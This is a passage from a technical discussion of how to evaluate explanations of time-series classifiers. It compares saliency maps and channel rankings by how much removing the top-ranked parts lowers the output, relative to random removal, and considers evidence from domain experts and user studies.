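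| Removed | Top-ranked | Random | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cells | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| One channel (100 cells) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The saliency map beats random removal by a larger margin than the channel ranking does. Removing the 30 highest-scored cells does 0.30 more damage than removing 30 random ones, while removing the top channel does only 0.20 more than removing a random channel. The channel ranking has the larger raw drop, 0.50 against 0.35, because removing any channel does a lot of damage. Dividing each drop by the number of cells removed would be a poor substitute for the random comparison, since it assumes that the effects of single cells add up.

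The margin still depends on how the cells for the random removal are chosen. The map's top cells probably form a few connected stretches, such as one heartbeat, while 30 cells chosen at random are scattered across the series and their neighbours remain in place. If removing randomly placed stretches of the same lengths lowered the output by 0.15, the map's margin would fall to 0.20 and the two explanations would tie. All the removals should also use the same filler.

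A small margin doesn't prove that a ranking is wrong, because even a perfect ranking has a small margin if the model relies on all ten channels to a similar degree. One can remove each channel in turn and check whether the top-ranked one has the largest effect. An equivalent check is impossible for the map, because there are more than 10^57 ways to choose 30 of its 1,000 cells. The comparison covers only one size of removal for each explanation, and the order could change with 10 cells or three channels.

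The same procedure works for columns of a table if both explanations refer to the same predictions. A global ranking may put age first because age matters for most patients, while the saliency map explains a patient for whom age hardly matters. Averaging the margins over many patients or using a local ranking avoids this mismatch. The heartbeat model has only two columns, age and sex, so a randomly chosen column is ranked first half the time, and the margin is not very informative.

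Even a careful comparison of margins doesn't show which explanation is more useful, because that depends on the task. A technician deciding which sensor to repair needs a ranking of channels, while a cardiologist looking for an abnormal beat needs to know when it happened.

### Evidence from experts and users

Nguyen and colleagues compared the maps that AMEE ranked highest with what specialists know about the data. One dataset contains spectra of two types of coffee, and the top-ranked map highlighted a region that reflects chlorogenic acid, a known chemical difference between them. Another records the hand movements of actors who either draw a gun and point it or just point a finger. The classes differ mainly just before the hand rises, when the actor reaches for the gun. The method that AMEE ranked last, LIME applied to ROCKET, did not highlight that moment. This agreement supports using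 AMEE to learn about the data, but specialists can't tell from chemistry or body movement which readings a particular classifier uses.

Chung and colleagues ran a user study of their explanations, which show important frequencies as well as times, and report that it confirmed the method is practical. But people can benefit from explanations that are unrelated to how the model works, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's thought experiment. A user study could test for this by giving some participants maps computed after randomizing the model's weights. If they did as well as participants given the original maps, the benefit could not come from information about the trained model.
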